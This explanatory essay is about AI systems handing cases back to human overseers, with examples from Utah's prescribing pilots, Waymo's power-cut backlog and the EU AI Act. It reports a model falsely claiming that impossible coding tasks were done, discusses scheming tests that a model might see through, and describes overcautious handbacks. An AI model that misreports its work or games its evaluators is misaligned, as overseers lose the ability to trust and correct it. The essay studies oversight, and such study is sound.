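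People could also attempt each case before opening the machine's work. Spending two minutes on each of the 100 returned cases would add 200 minutes per batch, almost as much time as doing the 45 easy cases. In the nutrition experiment, people who chose first and then saw the AI's answer showed no measurable learning. But choosing between two meals takes little thought, and writing down a possible cause for a bug may take more. Better evidence supports leaving the system's conclusion out of the handback, which may also take less time.

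Whatever remedy an organization chooses, it has to measure unaided skill separately, because output can hide a loss of skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that two competitive programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one uses it to support practice and the other to avoid it. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online contest site and linked them to competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds for these competitions admit programmers who use AI to support practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practice.

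The practice cases can provide a similar test, but only slowly. Suppose a team's unaided accuracy on easy cases falls from 98% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a manager needs about 266 cases from before it and 266 from after. At 45 cases per batch, collecting each set takes six batches for the whole team, but about 60 for one person in a team of ten, so individual staff need longer tests on old cases.

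## Whether handbacks keep people in control

Staff can be able to finish every case they receive and still have little control over the system that sends the cases. Oversight is people's ability to find out what a system is doing and to change or stop it, which is separate from accuracy, or how many of its results are right. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, dropped two drugs from its list of about 190 when the state revised its contract, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The AI had to stop renewing those two drugs regardless of how accurately it had handled them.

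Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button does not prove that people have effective control. A handback gives people more than a button because it puts a case that needs a decision in front of them. But the system chooses which cases they see, they may have too little time to consider them, and whoever signs off on the result may have no real power to refuse.

### What returned cases give an overseer

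An organization could instead have a person approve everything. Someone with an eight-hour day and 1,000 cases has 29 seconds for each, enough time to do little more than click "approve". If the system finishes 900 and hands back the other 100, where it is least reliable, the person has almost five minutes for each.

Handbacks also leave a record of what the system can't do, because each one shows how far the system got and what was missing. A bare refusal shows only that it stopped. If 40 of 100 returned emails came back because one client writes dates in an unusual format, a manager can have the format added or stop using the system for that client's email.

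Utah's AI office requires every clinical agreement to define when the AI must stop and hand the case to a person, for example when a patient's condition is getting worse or the records don't match. Companies must treat such an escalation as the tool working correctly, and they report their escalation rates to the state.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians reviewed both groups. For 1,000 requests, their judgements would look like this:

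| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass the case to a physician | 193 | 87 (overly cautious) |

Handbacks alone would not have revealed the 65 cases in the top row. Physicians saw these cases only because they receive every case in the first phase of the pilot.

### Cases the system never returns

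If a system hands back only the cases it is unsure about, the people overseeing it will not receive the cases it gets wrong with confidence.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine an extreme version of this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They consider a plan to have AI agents take over alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. People would use the results to decide whether the next AI is safe to release. The researchers argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

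One reason is that training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes the same shares of each:

| | Errors | Caught by reviewers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 26 | 9 | 17 |

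The work has improved, because reviewers now miss 17 errors instead of 26. But they catch only 35% of the errors, down from 74%. A manager who still assumed 74% would see nine caught errors and conclude that reviewers had missed about three, rather than 17.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model could read the name and work out what the test is for.

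AI agents' errors are also more likely to occur together, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten are wrong about one time in ten million. If all ten rely on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they are all wrong one time in five. An organization takes a similar risk if it uses one model to do the work and a copy of that model to decide which cases need a person.

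How much this matters depends on whether mistakes come to light on their own. In most fields, later work or real-world failures expose them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about alignment because people might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after releasing a dangerous system. Mistakes should be easier to catch in another Utah pilot, where Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments. Patients check in every week, so someone is likely to notice if a cream isn't working.

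The system's choices also affect what people see within each returned case. Doctronic's physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI never asked about a side effect, the physician would see no reason to object. A person who receives a handback therefore needs access to the original source, in this case the patient.

The best reply to this objection is to let people, as well as the AI, hand a case back. In Utah, patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and pharmacists can send any AI-generated refill to a physician. Both routes can bring back cases that the AI considered finished. Nolla's agreement also has fixed rules that exclude patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. These rules don't depend on the AI's confidence, but they do depend on the accuracy of its information. A clinic can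 check a patient's age independently, but if the AI underestimates how severe the acne is, the rule won't exclude the patient.

Random audits cover cases nobody thinks to question, though finding rare errors requires large samples. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest making agents point reviewers to important decisions in their work, much as a handoff note lists open questions. They doubt this will be enough, partly because human judgement has limits. Asking agents to flag decisions also relies on honest reporting, and agents sometimes leave out obstacles. The paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks, where a handback is the only right result. In 29% of attempts, GPT-5.5, an older model, falsely reported that it had finished.

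### When too many cases come back at once

People can oversee only as many cases as they have time for. Suppose the system in the running example receives 1,000 cases a day and returns 10% of them. Five people who spend 20 minutes on each case can finish 120 in an eight-hour day, so the organization has enough staff to handle a return rate of up to 12%.

Then the return rate rises to 20%. The team receives 200 cases a day and finishes 120, so the backlog grows by 80 a day. After a five-day week, 400 cases are waiting. When the rate falls back to 10%, the team has time for only 20 extra cases a day, so it needs another 20 working days to catch up. In general, if the team can finish *s* cases a day, a surge of *a* cases a day lasts *t* days, and the normal number is *n*, clearing the backlog takes

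*t* × (*a* − *s*) / (*s* − *n*) days

Delays begin before the team reaches its limit, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A standard queueing model gives these average waits before anyone opens a case:

| Return rate | Returned cases per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 15 minutes |
| 11% | 110 | 38 minutes |
| 11.8% | 118 | Almost 4 hours |
| 20% | 200 | Grows every day |

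The team could avoid a backlog by finishing all 200 cases, but it would then have 12 minutes for each instead of 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure in research, where agents can produce work faster than people can review it carefully. The system could also keep the 80 cases where a person would help least, which would make the queue look manageable but add errors that no one notices.

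Good handbacks increase a team's capacity. If partial work cuts the time per case from 20 minutes to 10, the same five people can finish 240 cases a day, enough for the surge. The team loses this extra capacity if a manager has already used the time saved to employ fewer people.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis already hand very small parts of a problem back to people. When a car meets a situation it can't resolve, it sends a question to a team of "fleet response" staff, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes. A person answers, and the car still does the driving. Answering usually takes far less time than steering the car remotely would, so a small team can support many cars, provided the cars don't all send questions at once.

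On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the late answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over. Its account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

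At least three Waymo cars also hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews, so the people best placed to report a blocked street had to wait too.

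Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure". Unlike in the simple queue above, a backlog on a street can add new cases, because a stopped car may block others that then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and that remote assistance may struggle if it treats each car separately.

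Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests to staff, a precaution it introduced when its fleet was smaller. It is giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". To judge the change, an overseer would need to know how often staff corrected what the car was about to do. If they rarely did, removing the requests loses little, but if they often did, it removes people from decisions that they were improving.

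A designer could also reduce the number of questions while still leaving the decision to people. The dark signals had one cause, so one person could have decided how the whole fleet should treat them, leaving staff free to handle junctions with a crash or a police officer directing traffic. Similarly, a person can correct one bad track and let the software repair the rest of a shot. But a wrong decision about the signals would be much more harmful, because every car would follow it.

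Whatever the design, the system needs a safe way to wait for a person's answer. An email about lunch can wait overnight, but a car can't wait that long in the middle of a junction. Systems that work in public should therefore do less when the queue gets long, as Waymo did when it paused the service, and they should do so before delays cause harm.

### Responsibility without power

The person who receives a case may also take the blame for a result they could hardly influence. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and its makers.

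Utah's prescribing pilots could put physicians in this position. Every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence, including those that no physician sees until later, if at all. The state's AI office says that a physician approves each refill either directly or through a protocol physicians set for the AI. In the later stages, a physician's control therefore lies mainly in the protocol. That control can be real if the physician wrote the protocol and can change it, but not if the company can alter it without the physician's consent. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Oskowitz is a doctor, but it matters more whether the physicians named on the prescriptions could veto such a change.

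How refusals are handled also indicates how much power the reviewing physicians have. When a Doctronic physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the request and usually disagreed with the first. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 91% for the first physician alone. Sending only the refusals for a second opinion can raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer measure would also send a sample of the approvals to a second physician. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which suggests that many of the disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

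The reply to Elish's objection is to place responsibility on whoever has the power. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is more explicit. It makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its AI and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

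Utah may soon define what counts as a real review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state published on 24 November. A review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider had assessed what the AI produced for that particular patient before the patient received it. The draft also distinguishes three classes of system:

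- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a provider decides.
- A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later.
- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

A handback fits the first class if the physician has the time and information to decide. The classes would make it harder for a company to claim that a physician who sees one case in ten decided all of them. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider and leave patients free to sue for malpractice.

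### How Utah and the EU regulate human review

Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026, specifies how many of the AI's decisions people see. Its chief medical adviser gave patient numbers to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and the state's AI office describes what physicians do at each stage:

| Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
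| About the next 500 | Physicians review prescriptions each week, after the AI has issued them |
| Later patients | Physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

The two accounts don't fully match. The state says a company can apply for the second stage only after hundreds of cases in which physicians and the AI agreed at least 95% of the time and the AI missed no "hard stops", the rules that force it to hand over a case.

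Testing more cases makes an AI less likely to pass by luck. If physicians really agreed with the AI only 90% of the time, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases, but well under 1% over 300. Hard stops are more difficult to test because they apply to few patients. If one patient in ten should trigger one, the first 100 patients would provide ten tests, and an AI that missed a quarter of hard stops would have a 6% chance of passing all ten.

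A system that earns independence through a good record should also have to show that record on each kind of case, because success on common cases is weak evidence of success on rare ones. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to leave its first phase, little more than one for each drug on its list. The revised contract requires 250 for each group of medications.

The state can also reverse the process. A critical failure or severe harm to a patient must send the pilot back to full review by physicians. This is strong control in principle, but it could create a sudden backlog of reviews. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100. If full review means two approvals for each prescription, as in the first stage, physicians would have to do 2,000 reviews a month instead of 100. A company that employs only enough physicians for the sample would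 have to keep patients waiting or stop accepting them.

The European Union regulates what overseers must be able to do, rather than how much they see. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use the systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which is directly relevant when people are held responsible for results they have no power to change.

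These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027. According to Data Protection Report (2026), they will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, and the delay gives a European committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

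Each approach leaves a gap that the other could fill. A company could comply with Utah's first stage even if its physicians approved every prescription in five seconds. Another could satisfy Article 14 with excellent controls that overseers seldom have reason to use, because the article sets no minimum number of cases for them to see. A stronger rule would require human review of a set share of cases, as Utah does, give reviewers the authority to refuse, as the EU does, and limit how many cases each reviewer handles in a day.

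### What a handback rate can tell an overseer

The handback rate, the share of cases that a system returns, is easy to measure, and a sudden rise is a useful alarm. If the running example's system normally returns 100 of 1,000 cases a day, the daily count will usually vary by chance between about 81 and 119. A count of 200 means that the cases, the system or its threshold has changed. Separate rates for different groups can show where the system struggles, for example if it returns 40% of cases from one clinic and 10% from another.

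A normal handback rate is much less informative. Suppose the system starts to finish nine cases a day that it used to return, and gets them all wrong. Silent errors double from 9 to 18, but returned cases fall only from 100 to 91, so the day looks ordinary.

A large fall in the handback rate can be good or bad. Doctronic's rate would fall from 28% to about 19% if its AI stopped returning the 87 cases per 1,000 that physicians thought it was overly cautious to return. It would fall just as far if the AI stopped recognizing 87 of the 193 patients per 1,000 who did need a physician. Utah's AI office has said it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. It also says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by returning fewer cases. That is hard to achieve completely, because companies pay for the physicians who take the returned cases. Nolla, for example,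 charges patients a $4.99 subscription and has to provide free consultations with a physician around the clock.

To interpret the handback rate, an overseer needs to know how many cases the AI returned unnecessarily and how many it finished that needed a person. In Doctronic's results, physicians considered 31% of the returned cases unnecessary. Of the renewals that the AI recommended, 9% needed more information according to the first physician, and 3% were approved by neither physician. Physicians can count all the cases that the AI should have returned only while they review every case. If they later check 10% of the renewals from 1,000 requests a month, they will see 72. At a rate of 3%, about two of those would be mistakes, too few to show within a month whether the rate has doubled.
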